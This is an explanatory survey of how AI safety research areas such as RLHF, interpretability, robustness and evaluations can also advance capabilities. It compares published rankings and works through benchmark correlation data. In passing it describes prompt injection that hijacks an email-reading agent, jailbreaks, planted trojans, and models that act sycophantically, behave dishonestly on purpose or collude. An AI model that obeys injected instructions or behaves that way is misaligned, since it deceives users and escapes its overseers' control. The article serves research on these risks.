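# How much different kinds of AI safety research also advance AI capabilities

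## What is a capability externality, and why rank research areas by it?

A capability externality is a side effect of AI safety research that makes AI systems more capable or leads companies to build or deploy them sooner. One example comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model on people's judgments of which of its answers are better. Researchers developed RLHF to make models follow human wishes, but it also makes them better products, because people prefer useful and correct answers. "Externality" comes from economics, where it means a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no say in the activity that caused it.

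Safety research is work on reducing the risks and harms of building and using AI. The term has no sharp boundary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers only technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and leaves out policy research. People who compare externalities usually include policy research.

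General capabilities are skills useful across most tasks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives as examples a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems and its ability to make sequences of decisions in typical environments. ("X-risk" means existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.) A model that gets better at planning has gained a general capability, but one that only gets better at refusing to help with a crime has not.

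Discussions of the side effect keep returning to eight areas of research:

- Preference learning trains a model on human judgments of which outputs are better, and RLHF is its best-known form.
- Interpretability, also known as transparency research, is the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model, including how it represents concepts and arrives at its outputs.
- Scalable oversight covers methods that help people judge AI work too hard or too long for them to check unaided, for instance by having two strong models debate in front of a weaker judge.
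- Robustness research tries to keep a model behaving as intended when it meets unfamiliar inputs or deliberate attacks, among them "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get past its safeguards.
- Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give real help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
- Formal verification aims at mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification, though Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge the existing methods inadequate for language models.
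- Weight security protects model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and tampering; whoever copies the weights has the model.
- Governance research deals with rules, standards and institutions for AI, and with technical means of enforcing them, such as ways to confirm how much computing power a developer used to train a model.

### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the idea with three models. A researcher starts with model A and tries to improve it on a safety metric, such as how well it flags inputs unlike anything it saw in training (anomaly detection). One method produces model B, which scores higher than A on the safety metric and the same on general capabilities. Another produces model C, which scores higher than A on both. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the rise in general capabilities from A to C a capabilities externality.

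Researchers can report safety progress that comes from better general capabilities without meaning to mislead anyone. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better anomaly detectors, so someone who builds a better classifier will see the anomaly detection score rise and can report that as progress on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that this progress would have happened anyway, because so many people already work on accuracy. They want safety research to improve safety by more than it would have improved by default.

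It is also unclear whether C is safer than A overall, even though C scores better on one safety metric. A more intelligent model avoids more mistakes, but it can do more damage if someone directs it maliciously or loses control of it. B's better score is much easier to interpret. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not regard capabilities as bad in themselves. They ask researchers to measure both safety and capabilities and improve the balance between them. They suggest that more cautious researchers follow a minimal-externality rule, choosing work that leaves general capabilities almost unchanged.

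Two of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples show how C-type progress happens. Some researchers treat modelling user preferences as a safety goal, but users prefer smarter models, so training on users' ratings of summaries or code can amount to making the model smarter. Truthfulness is more mixed. They divide it into accuracy, calibration (stating the right degree of confidence) and honesty (reporting what the model internally holds to be true). Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. If they are right, any ranking of whole research areas will be coarse, because projects with the same stated goal can have quite different effects on capabilities.

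### How the side effect travels

The three-model picture compares finished models and leaves out both the market and what other researchers later do with a method. An externality can arise in at least three ways, and people who disagree about its size are often thinking of different ones.

In a knowledge spillover, someone reuses a safety finding or method to build more capable models. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialised human feedback, concedes that better reward modelling may bring further capability gains in leading systems. (A reward model predicts how people would rate an output, and developers then train another model to score well on its predictions.) The concession appears in the paper's answers to a risk questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika designed for researchers to attach to their papers. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that developers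 could use scalable oversight to push capabilities past the point where people can reliably monitor them. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), a survey on research priorities in AI reliability and security, worried that work on forecasting AI capabilities could enable advances that offset its safety benefit. These are all judgments about what could happen, and none traces a particular safety result into a particular model.

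The deployment effect can occur without any gain in ability. Consider an AI agent that reads a company's email. An attacker can hijack the agent by hiding instructions in a message, which is known as prompt injection. A defence against this teaches the model no new skill, but a company that had kept the agent away from its email might now start using it. Casper and colleagues describe concerns about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents, and they present progress on them as both a safeguard and a way to enable innovation. The model with this defence is a model B in the three-model picture. Its capability score is unchanged, but it may reach customers months earlier than A would have.

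Deploying AI systems can also advance capabilities. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), difficulties with alignment (getting AI to behave as intended) may slow capability development to some degree, because developers cannot make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research. If so, a safety method that lets a laboratory trust its own research agents would help it build its next model faster, even if it never sold those agents.

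The attention effect occurs when safety work draws money, talent or government interest into AI development. For example, an evaluator might publish a test in which a model finds serious security holes in widely used software. The evaluator means it as a warning, but an investor or a defence ministry may read it as evidence that the technology is worth having. Hendrycks accepts that talk of existential risk could draw investment into AI, but he does not think this is a good reason to give up on safety or keep the subject quiet.

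The same work can rank low on one route and high on another. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in their questionnaire for a well-known paper on adversarial training, in which researchers train an image classifier on inputs altered to fool it. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training considerably more expensive, so its direct effect on general capabilities is negative. They add that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models, a spillover they regard as a one-off. Neither observation concerns the deployment effect, which could also be positive, since a classifier that is hard to fool might well attract buyers who would not use an ordinary one.

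Interpretability raises the same difficulty. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on AI transparency, argues that its method does not broadly improve general capabilities, because the underlying model stays fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour. This is a fair answer about that one model, but it does not cover what other researchers might learn from the findings about building a better model, or whether a company would be more willing to sell a model that it can steer. Running a dangerous-capability evaluation does not change the model at all, so any externality has to come from what people do with the result.

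### Whether commercial value counts

Hendrycks counts only effects on general capabilities as capability externalities. He grants that companies are more likely to deploy a system that looks safe, but he considers this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He argues that general capabilities can be measured and are a dominant factor in AI development. He also thinks that a definition covering every bad side effect would be too broad, because people could use it to defund almost any safety measure on the ground that it creates a false sense of security. The questionnaire he wrote with Mazeika likewise lists "economic utility" separately from general capabilities.

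Bucknall and colleagues draw the boundary more widely. They introduce capability externalities as gains in model performance that accompany gains in safety, with RLHF as their example. But when they explain how safety research could advance the global frontier of AI, they also include results that developers can repurpose to make a system more suitable for deployment.

The disagreement is sharpest over robustness and honesty. Hendrycks says that most research on adversarial robustness has no externality and that honesty research has had none so far. Paul Christiano, who did some of the early work on human feedback, replies that practical progress on either problem would make AI products more valuable, because unreliability keeps machine learning out of many applications and confident false statements are a major obstacle to commercial use. Hendrycks answers that value differs from general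 capability.

Christiano, however, objects to the wide definition. He says people often seem to use "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term. He finds that very fuzzy and a particularly poor basis for telling researchers what to avoid, since many kinds of safety progress consist of solving problems that customers already have.

Both definitions have a weakness. The narrow one separates general capabilities from commercial value less cleanly than Hendrycks suggests, because Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire counts helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities, and both are closely tied to commercial value. The wide one has no common unit for comparing a product launch that comes a month early with a model that reasons slightly better. Much of the confusion goes away when people say whether they mean better capabilities or an earlier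 release. Two people can then agree that a jailbreak defence brings a model's release forward without improving its reasoning, and argue about how much the earlier release matters.

### Why the size of the effect matters

The usual worry is about time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) contains a careful version of it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can.) Suppose developers move through successive levels of capability twice as fast. Each generation of AI systems then lasts half as long before the next one replaces it, researchers have half as long to use it for safety work, and they reach every later level having learned less. One can write this down. Let safety research advance at rate $r_k$ while the best systems stand at level $k$, and let that level last for a time $t_k$. The safety progress made before level $n$ is

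$$S_n = \sum_{k<n} r_k t_k.$$

Doubling the pace of development halves every $t_k$, and so halves $S_n$ if the rates stay the same. But the rates might also fall, because fierce competition gives developers a reason to move both people and AI systems from safety research to capabilities.

The same sum shows why areas are worth comparing by the size of the effect. A safety method with an externality raises some of the $r_k$ and shortens some of the $t_k$. If it raised every rate by 10 per cent and shortened every interval by 1 per cent, $S_n$ would rise by about 9 per cent. If it raised every rate by 1 per cent and shortened every interval by 10 per cent, $S_n$ would fall by about 9 per cent. These figures are invented, and much of the dispute is over what the real ones are.

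Capability externalities also matter to governments. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a state may hesitate to do joint safety research with a rival if the results could advance harmful capabilities worldwide or help the rival more than itself.

Many people, however, think capability progress is a large part of what makes AI systems safe, and they are partly right. Pretraining, the initial training on large bodies of data, makes models more accurate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika note that it also improves robustness and monitoring. A model that understands the world better is less likely to cause unintended consequences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes capability failures, where a system lacks the skill to do the right thing, from goal-related failures, where it aims at the wrong thing. More capability should reduce capability failures, but it does not by itself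 correct a wrong goal and may help the system pursue that goal more effectively. Consistent with this, Casper and colleagues report that leading models make fewer accidental false statements than they used to, while researchers have documented separate incidents of strategic dishonesty.

Christiano agrees that a smarter system is less likely to cause harm by mistake, such as by crashing a car or starting a war because it misread the strategic situation. He worries more about systems that would try to cause harm, and for those he thinks what matters is how safe a system is once it reaches a given level of capability. Weaker systems could not have done the harm, so reaching the dangerous level sooner does not improve safety. But he also thinks it would be a mistake to avoid all safety work that makes AI more useful, because that would give up realistic approaches to safety for small delays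 in adoption.

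## Who has ranked the areas, and where do the rankings disagree?

The two most systematic comparisons of safety areas address different questions. In 2022, Hendrycks and a co-author asked whether progress in each area would also improve general capabilities. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues asked which areas rival states could safely work on together. Both groups relied on their own judgment, backed by examples, and neither measured an effect.

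### The Pragmatic AI Safety list

The 2022 comparison appears in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts for people worried about existential risk, and covers twelve areas. For each area, Hendrycks and his co-author estimate how much general progress in AI would help solve the problem, and separately how much solving the problem would help general progress. Only the second estimate concerns externalities, though people often confuse the two. For instance, a better understanding of the world will make it easier for a model to apply moral principles, but teaching it moral principles doesn't necessarily improve its understanding of the world.

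The list's writers chose problems that they thought researchers could work on without externalities, so nearly every verdict is favourable, and neither RLHF nor scalable oversight has an entry. Their reasons, and the kinds of work they wanted people to avoid, are more useful than the verdicts.

Their verdicts are easiest to accept for methods that leave the model alone. Most research on anomaly detection takes a finished model and tries to extract a better warning score from it. Many calibration methods adjust the stated confidence of a fixed model and do not touch its accuracy. Hendrycks adds a warning about how researchers measure calibration. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the probability a model states and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. If a model is right a fraction $p$ of the time and always states a confidence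 of $p$, its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

A model that is right 70 per cent of the time then scores 0.21, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.09. The second model's better score comes entirely from its higher accuracy. Someone who used this score as the main summary of calibration could report a capability gain as a safety gain.

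Hendrycks also ranks trojans and power-averseness low, for different reasons. Trojans are hidden behaviours planted in a model and set off by a secret trigger. He thinks trojan attacks are too specialised to be useful elsewhere and that the defences mainly serve safety. Power-averseness, or training models to avoid gaining more power than a task needs, should reduce general capabilities because it limits the model's options. He also sees this as an obstacle, since few companies or armies would want such a model.

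In several areas, including honesty, the verdict depends on which project a researcher picks. Hendrycks again prefers honesty to truthfulness, which includes accuracy, but he warns that a lie detector might reveal that a model knows more than its answers show. Developers could then draw out more advanced abilities. He suggests that researchers may avoid this by studying a model's concept of truth instead of querying its knowledge.

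He draws a similar line within moral decision-making. He repeats his objection to training on task preferences, such as which film or summary people like more, and recommends teaching models about wellbeing, impartiality and other long-standing moral considerations instead. Some moral theories judge an act by its consequences, which gives researchers a reason to build models that predict the world better, but he advises them to use the predictive ability a model already has.

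How adversarial robustness research affects capabilities depends on the type of data. Nearly all the methods for image models leave accuracy on ordinary images unchanged or lower it. In text, program-generated attacks do little for general capabilities, but hand-written adversarial examples seem to improve them. Hendrycks does not explain the difference, but perhaps hand-written examples are just good training data.

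Research on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work well with people and one another, could make agents better at games in general. Hendrycks thinks researchers can reduce this risk by giving agents cooperative dispositions, such as a readiness to help strangers. He also wants researchers to avoid methods that would help AI systems collude.

The entry on cyberdefence is more dated. Hendrycks expected most of the work to be engineering that applied existing models without improving them. He limited the area to clearly defensive tools such as malware detectors and excluded automated penetration testers, programs that break into systems to find their weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent, and its priorities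 include faster patching and AI tools that favour defenders. Patching a vulnerability and exploiting it both start with finding it, so useful defence now draws on much the same skill he wanted to exclude.

Hendrycks's verdict on interpretability, which the list calls transparency, also reflects the state of the field when he wrote it. He said that its insights had not helped anyone improve models and that it was having no effect on capabilities research. He also gave it the lowest of his three grades for tractability and said that it had missed its own goals, such as finding a function that another person had planted in a model. A field that had produced so little for safety researchers was unlikely to have produced much for anyone else, but this does not imply that better interpretability tools would be equally harmless. He left out work on scaling laws, which describe how performance improves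 with size, data and computing power, because studying them may have externalities even though it helps people understand models.

### Cooperation between rivals

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which a state could come to regret working on AI safety with a rival such as the United States or China:

- The work could advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, including harmful ones.
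- It could help the rival more than the state itself, and so narrow or reverse a lead.
- It could expose sensitive information. To study how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to describe that infrastructure in detail.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these criteria to four areas where international cooperation had begun or had prominent advocates. Their ratings range only from "minimal" to "moderate", and they call the assessment preliminary.

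Shared protocols do best, with a minimal rating on all four risks. Such protocols include safety frameworks, standards for reporting AI incidents and standards for protecting model weights. Writing a protocol mostly means putting existing knowledge into an agreed form, so the parties don't need to discover anything new or reveal anything secret. The main drawback is that states and companies sometimes use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

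Bucknall and colleagues also judge verification mechanisms suitable. These are technical ways to confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used in a training run. Confirming a claim about a system does not usually improve the system, and the parties can agree in advance on what to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory with sensors of a set resolution. Inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its security, and a partner could build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws would help with the second problem.

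Bucknall and colleagues count formal verification as a verification mechanism and note a possible externality. Model checking, which tests a system's possible behaviour against a formal specification, could reveal properties of the system that its developers did not know about.

Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation between rivals is harder on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not conclude that rivals should avoid these areas. Software and computing clusters built for safety research can also serve capabilities research, although so much infrastructure already exists that a little more may not matter. An evaluation measures a model without improving it, but good evaluators look for ways to get the best performance out of a model (elicitation). The instruction to "think step by step" raised language models' scores on many tasks, and developers later put it into the standing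 instructions of some reasoning models. Evaluations of biological or cyber capabilities can also require specialist knowledge that governments would not want to share.

The risk of cooperating with a rival is different from spillover to the whole field. Suppose American evaluators teach Chinese colleagues an elicitation technique that every leading American laboratory already uses. China may catch up a little, but the frontier does not advance. A list of weak points in a power grid would be dangerous to hand over but would not help anyone build a better model. By contrast, if both countries adopted a new training method at the same time, the frontier would advance, but the gap between them might not change.

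Only the rating for the global frontier bears directly on capability externalities. The four areas have similar ratings on that criterion, with verification mechanisms and protocols at "minimal" and infrastructure and evaluations at "minimal/moderate". Concerns about secrets and sabotage account for at least as much of the difference in their overall suitability as this rating does.

### Later agendas and surveys

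Later international research agendas are somewhat more favorable to evaluations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an "area of mutual interest". The 2026 edition uses this term for work on which developers can collaborate with minimal downside. It cites Bucknall and colleagues and gives as examples certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations.

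The 2026 edition does not answer the worry about elicitation. It calls for more reliable ways to elicit harmful capabilities, the kind of technique that Bucknall and colleagues thought too sensitive to share freely. It also isn't independent support for their other verdicts, because Bucknall contributed to it, as did two of his co-authors, Sören Mindermann as a lead writer and Yoshua Bengio as a member of the steering committee.

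*Expert Survey* ranked areas by importance and tractability but did not ask about externalities. It asked 53 researchers to rate areas from 1 to 5 on each measure, then multiplied the averages. The study of how new capabilities emerge as models grow came top, with 21.25 points out of 25, but this result is fragile because only three people rated the area's importance and four its tractability. The respondent mentioned earlier was worried about the side effects of this work, which also overlaps with the work on scaling laws that Hendrycks left out. A ranking by externality might therefore put it among the worst areas.

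In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo lists work labelled as alignment that he thinks has advanced capabilities or plausibly will. RLHF makes models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. Scalable oversight can catch misbehaviour, but Ngo also expects it to become important for producing high-quality synthetic training data. Interpretability lets people inspect a model and may also let them get more capable behaviour from it, for example through activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs.

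His other two examples are eliciting latent knowledge and agent foundations. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to reveal what it has learned but does not state. It could help developers use whatever AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, has learned about protein folding. Agent foundations is theoretical research on how goal-directed systems reason and choose. MIRI, an institute that worked on it, kept some of this research secret because it thought the results could advance capabilities.

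### The placements side by side

The table puts these judgments together. A blank cell means the source gives no verdict. The columns use different scales. In the column for Bucknall and colleagues, "minimal" refers only to the global frontier, and in the last column, "mutual interest" means that rivals could cooperate with little downside.

| Area | Hendrycks | Ngo | Bucknall and colleagues | *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* |
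|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Obvious for task preferences, avoidable for moral values | Yes, for RLHF | RLHF is an example of an externality, but has no rating | |
| Interpretability | None as of 2022 | Plausible | | |
| Scalable oversight | | Plausible | | Could push capabilities beyond reliable monitoring |
| Honesty and latent knowledge | Easier to avoid than for truthfulness, with a risk from lie detection | Plausible for latent knowledge | | |
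| Adversarial robustness | None or negative for most image methods, some for hand-written text attacks | | | |
| Anomaly detection | Very easy to avoid | | | |
| Calibration | None by default | | | |
| Trojans | Unlikely | | | |
| Power-averseness | Negative by default | | | |
| Cyberdefence | Little | | | |
| Cooperative AI | Avoidable with the right methods | | | |
| Agent foundations | | Possible | | |
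| Dangerous-capability evaluation | | | Minimal/moderate | Mutual interest, in part |
| Verification mechanisms, including formal verification | | | Minimal | Mutual interest, in part |
| Weight security | | | Minimal, for shared standards | |
| Governance protocols and standards | | | Minimal | Mutual interest, for risk-management standards |
| Shared research infrastructure | | | Minimal/moderate | |

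Agreement is strongest on preference learning. Hendrycks, Ngo, and Bucknall and colleagues all treat at least its best-known forms as advancing capabilities, although they classify research for different purposes. Ngo and the Singapore agenda both expect scalable oversight to help capabilities. Hendrycks and Ngo also agree on a narrower point, that extracting a model's hidden knowledge could make the model more useful, though Hendrycks regards honesty as a fairly safe choice and Ngo does not discuss it by that name.

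The rankings disagree most clearly about interpretability. Part of that disagreement may come from describing different periods, since Hendrycks described what the field had done by 2022 and Ngo described what its techniques will make possible, so they could both be right. The disagreement over evaluations is milder. Bucknall and colleagues see a small risk of advancing the frontier and a larger risk of exposing national secrets, while the Singapore agenda puts more weight on the shared benefit.

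Much of the rest depends on one source. The verdicts on anomaly detection, calibration, trojans, power-averseness, cyberdefence and cooperative AI all come from Hendrycks and his co-author, who were arguing that safety researchers could find plenty to do without advancing capabilities. They may still be right, and readers can check the reasoning on calibration and anomaly detection, because a method that leaves the model fixed cannot have made it better at ordinary tasks. Readers have to take more of the verdict on cooperative AI on trust.

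The low rankings for governance, formal verification and weight security have a different weakness. They come from a paper on international cooperation, which covers only the parts of these areas that states might work on together. For weight security, that means shared standards, which the paper rates together with other protocols. A new method for protecting weights inside a company's data centre could have quite different effects, and none of these sources rates that kind of work.

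### Can anyone sort research by its impacts?

Ngo thinks it is nearly hopeless to classify individual pieces of research by their effects, because important discoveries tend to connect seemingly separate subjects, often in ways that nobody sees until the work is under way. Early physicists who studied the motions of the stars arrived at laws that also govern objects on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led him to principles that apply to all life. Ngo expects a major advance in understanding neural networks to be useful in just as many ways. If so, the effect on capabilities is hardest to predict for the research that would help safety most.

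Ngo further objects that researchers disagree about which effects are good because they disagree about what the danger is. People who think alignment is very difficult are more likely to see existing safety research as useless or harmful, whereas Christiano has defended work on RLHF and language-model agents. Ngo also thinks that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research for AGI, since it improves performance on narrow tasks and will not generalise very far.

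He would sort research by its approach. He considers work more alignment-like the more it focuses on rare worst-case failures rather than average performance, and the more it tries to understand what happens inside a model rather than make the model work. Scaling up models is the least alignment-like and agent foundations the most, with RLHF, scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a network's internal mechanisms) in between. He admits that the exact placements are subjective. They also don't rank research by its externalities, since MIRI kept some of its agent foundations work secret even though that field is at the alignment end.

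Ngo's objection is convincing about breakthroughs, but most research projects are not breakthroughs, and a funder often has to choose between two specific proposals. One team might propose training a model on people's ratings of its summaries, while another might propose correcting a model's stated confidence without changing anything else about the model. The funder can easily predict that the summary project is more likely to produce a more capable model. Hendrycks draws distinctions of this kind between honesty and truthfulness, between moral values and task preferences, and between automated and hand-written attacks on text models. These distinctions can be useful to a researcher even if his verdict on the area as a whole is too generous.

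Such comparisons are more reliable about the model a team is working on than about what other people will do with the team's ideas, so a good part of Ngo's objection still stands for knowledge spillovers. Even there, a project's externality has to be weighed against its chance of helping to solve alignment. A reviewer of Ngo's essay accepts that a lot of research inevitably helps both safety and capabilities, but argues that work which only records surface patterns, or which is good enough only where failures are tolerable, is often sufficient to advance capabilities and unlikely to solve alignment. On this argument, such work is the worse choice even if deeper research also has an externality.

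## Can benchmarks separate safety progress from capability progress?

The rankings above rest on judgment. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace some of that judgment with measurement. They checked how closely dozens of models' scores on common safety benchmarks followed the models' general capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined followed general capability closely. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, as a company might do if it trained a larger model and advertised its higher score on a truthfulness test. Hendrycks and Mazeika both worked on the paper, so it is not an independent check on their earlier views.

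### How to compute a capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because scores vary more on some tests than on others.

They then reduce each row to a single number. A plain average would do this, but they use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on test $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight that this first principal component gives to the test, the model's capability score is

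$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}.$$

Tests that separate the models well get more weight. But in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that summarises the paper, one of its authors says they suspect that plain averages would give very similar results.

Ren and colleagues did this separately for 27 base models, which have had only their initial training, and 26 chat models, which have been trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The first component explains 78.3 per cent of the variance in test scores among the base models and 70.8 per cent among the chat models. One number therefore captures most of the differences in capability, though it leaves 29.2 per cent of the variance among chat models unexplained.

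The last step is to compare the capability scores with each safety benchmark, after reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always means safer. Ren and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and ignores the size of the gaps between models. If there are $n$ models, no ties, and a difference $d_i$ between model $i$'s two ranks, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

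Suppose five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their ranks on a safety benchmark are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. Only the last two models swap places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. On another safety benchmark, their ranks are 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The squared differences are 4, 9, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 26, so the correlation is $1 - 156/120 = -0.3$. Someone who knew only the capability ranks could guess the first safety ranking almost exactly but would do badly on the second.

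Ren and colleagues report these correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90 per cent. For comparison, their capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5 per cent on average among chat models. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues argue that a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to tell apart from a capability test. They count correlations below 40 per cent as low.

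That cut-off is a convention, but it is close to the smallest correlation that can be distinguished from chance with 26 models. If two rankings of 26 models were unrelated, their correlation would still be above 39 per cent or below −39 per cent about one time in twenty. This calculation assumes that the models are independent of one another, but eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of the same model, Qwen 1.5.

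### Results by area

The table gives the main results in per cent. The sign shows whether more capable models score as safer (positive) or less safe (negative). Calibration is compared with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, instead of the capability score.

| Area | Benchmark | What a high score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alignment | MT-Bench | A language model rates the conversation highly | 78.7 | 64.2 |
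| | Chatbot Arena | People prefer the answers to those of rival models | 62.1 | |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2 | 70.3 |
| | MACHIAVELLI | Plays text adventure games less ruthlessly | −49.9 | −48.3 |
| | Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous | Avoids stereotypes when the text leaves the answer open | −37.3 | 30.8 |
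| | BBQ, disambiguated | Answers correctly when the text settles the matter | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | Does not favour stereotyped sentences | 28.5 | −31.6 |
| | Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2 | 14.1 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2 | 69.7 |
| Calibration | Brier score | Gives probabilities close to the outcomes | 95.5 | 98.6 |
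| | RMS calibration error | States confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1 | 2.5 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7 | 80.4 |
| | QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| Adversarial robustness | ANLI | Copes with text problems chosen to fool older models | 81.5 | 74.5 |
| | AdvGLUE | Copes with typos, paraphrases and similar changes | 65.5 | |
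| | Human-written jailbreaks | Does not give in to harmful requests | −31.4 | −79.2 |
| | GCG | Resists jailbreaks that a program has optimised | −28.4 | −61.5 |
| Misuse | WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 | −92.5 |
| | WMDP, chemistry | Lacks knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1 | −90.8 |
| | WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0 | −88.4 |

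In machine ethics, bias, calibration and adversarial robustness, scores on some benchmarks correlate closely with capability, while scores on others do not. ETHICS, which Hendrycks helped create, has one of the highest correlations, but more capable models do worse on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures what a model knows about morality, while the other two measure how it tends to behave. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlations, because they think verbal arguments have been a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability.

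The two halves of BBQ differ in a similar way. In the disambiguated half, the passage contains the answer, so a model mostly needs to read well. BBQ includes that half for comparison with the ambiguous questions. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported it as a safety result.

The calibration figures confirm Hendrycks's warning that the Brier score rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues split the score into two parts, one that measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy and one that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. RMS calibration error is the square root of the first part and is almost unrelated to accuracy. The Brier score still works well for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy stays fixed.

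The older robustness benchmarks are fixed sets of difficult text, which better models now handle much as they handle any other text. This is not true of jailbreaks. The same split appears among image models. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, has a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on a collection of naturally confusing photographs, but a −41.8 per cent correlation with resistance to small computed changes in the pixels. This fits Hendrycks's view that the effect of robustness work depends on the type of attack.

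A strong negative correlation is to be expected for misuse, because WMDP tests knowledge and inverts the score. Whether a model should lose safety points for knowing more is a question of values. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that greater knowledge can make a model less safe. On this view, GPT-5 may count as worse than GPT-2 because it could produce weapon designs that GPT-2 could not.

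### What the correlation leaves open

A capabilities correlation is evidence of how much general progress helps with a safety problem. A capability externality is the effect of safety work on general progress, so a low correlation does not prove a low externality.

Sycophancy, for example, was worse in the study's more capable models, so nobody could raise the safety score just by building a bigger model. But if a team reduced sycophancy by training a model to check users' claims against what it already knows, the model might also answer ordinary questions more accurately. The team could not have predicted that gain from the negative correlation.

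The high figures for preference alignment also do not show how much RLHF has added to any model's capabilities, though they are consistent with the claim that people prefer smarter models.

Ren and colleagues mainly use the correlations to make a different argument, about counterfactual impact. If a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, then companies will improve it anyway, and safety researchers should work on something else. They call this a "bitter lesson" for safety, after an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton on how methods that exploit growing computing power tend to outperform others. The argument is reasonable as long as the correlation lasts and the benchmark captures the property people care about. The summary post acknowledges that neither is certain. TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models, and the post predicts the same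 pattern for sycophancy.

A correlation across models doesn't show that capability causes the higher safety score either. One commenter on the post notes that newer models may be more capable and also have had more safety training. Choosing models that have had special safety training could also lower a benchmark's correlation. And if developers routinely removed weapons knowledge from their best models, WMDP's negative correlation could turn positive. The author who replied accepts that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models are included, and thinks the method makes most sense among models trained in similar ways.

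Ren and colleagues say that using base models instead of chat models generally changes the results little, but jailbreaks are an exception. With human-written jailbreaks, the correlation with capabilities is −79.2 per cent among base models and −31.4 per cent among chat models. Base models have had no training in refusal, so the more capable ones are presumably better at doing what the prompt asks, a link that chat training weakens.

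The correlation also ignores how much scores vary. If every model scored between 90 and 91 per cent on a safety test, in exact order of capability, the correlation would be perfect, but the improvement would be too small for a company to present as significant. MACHIAVELLI comes close to this, because its scores varied little between models.

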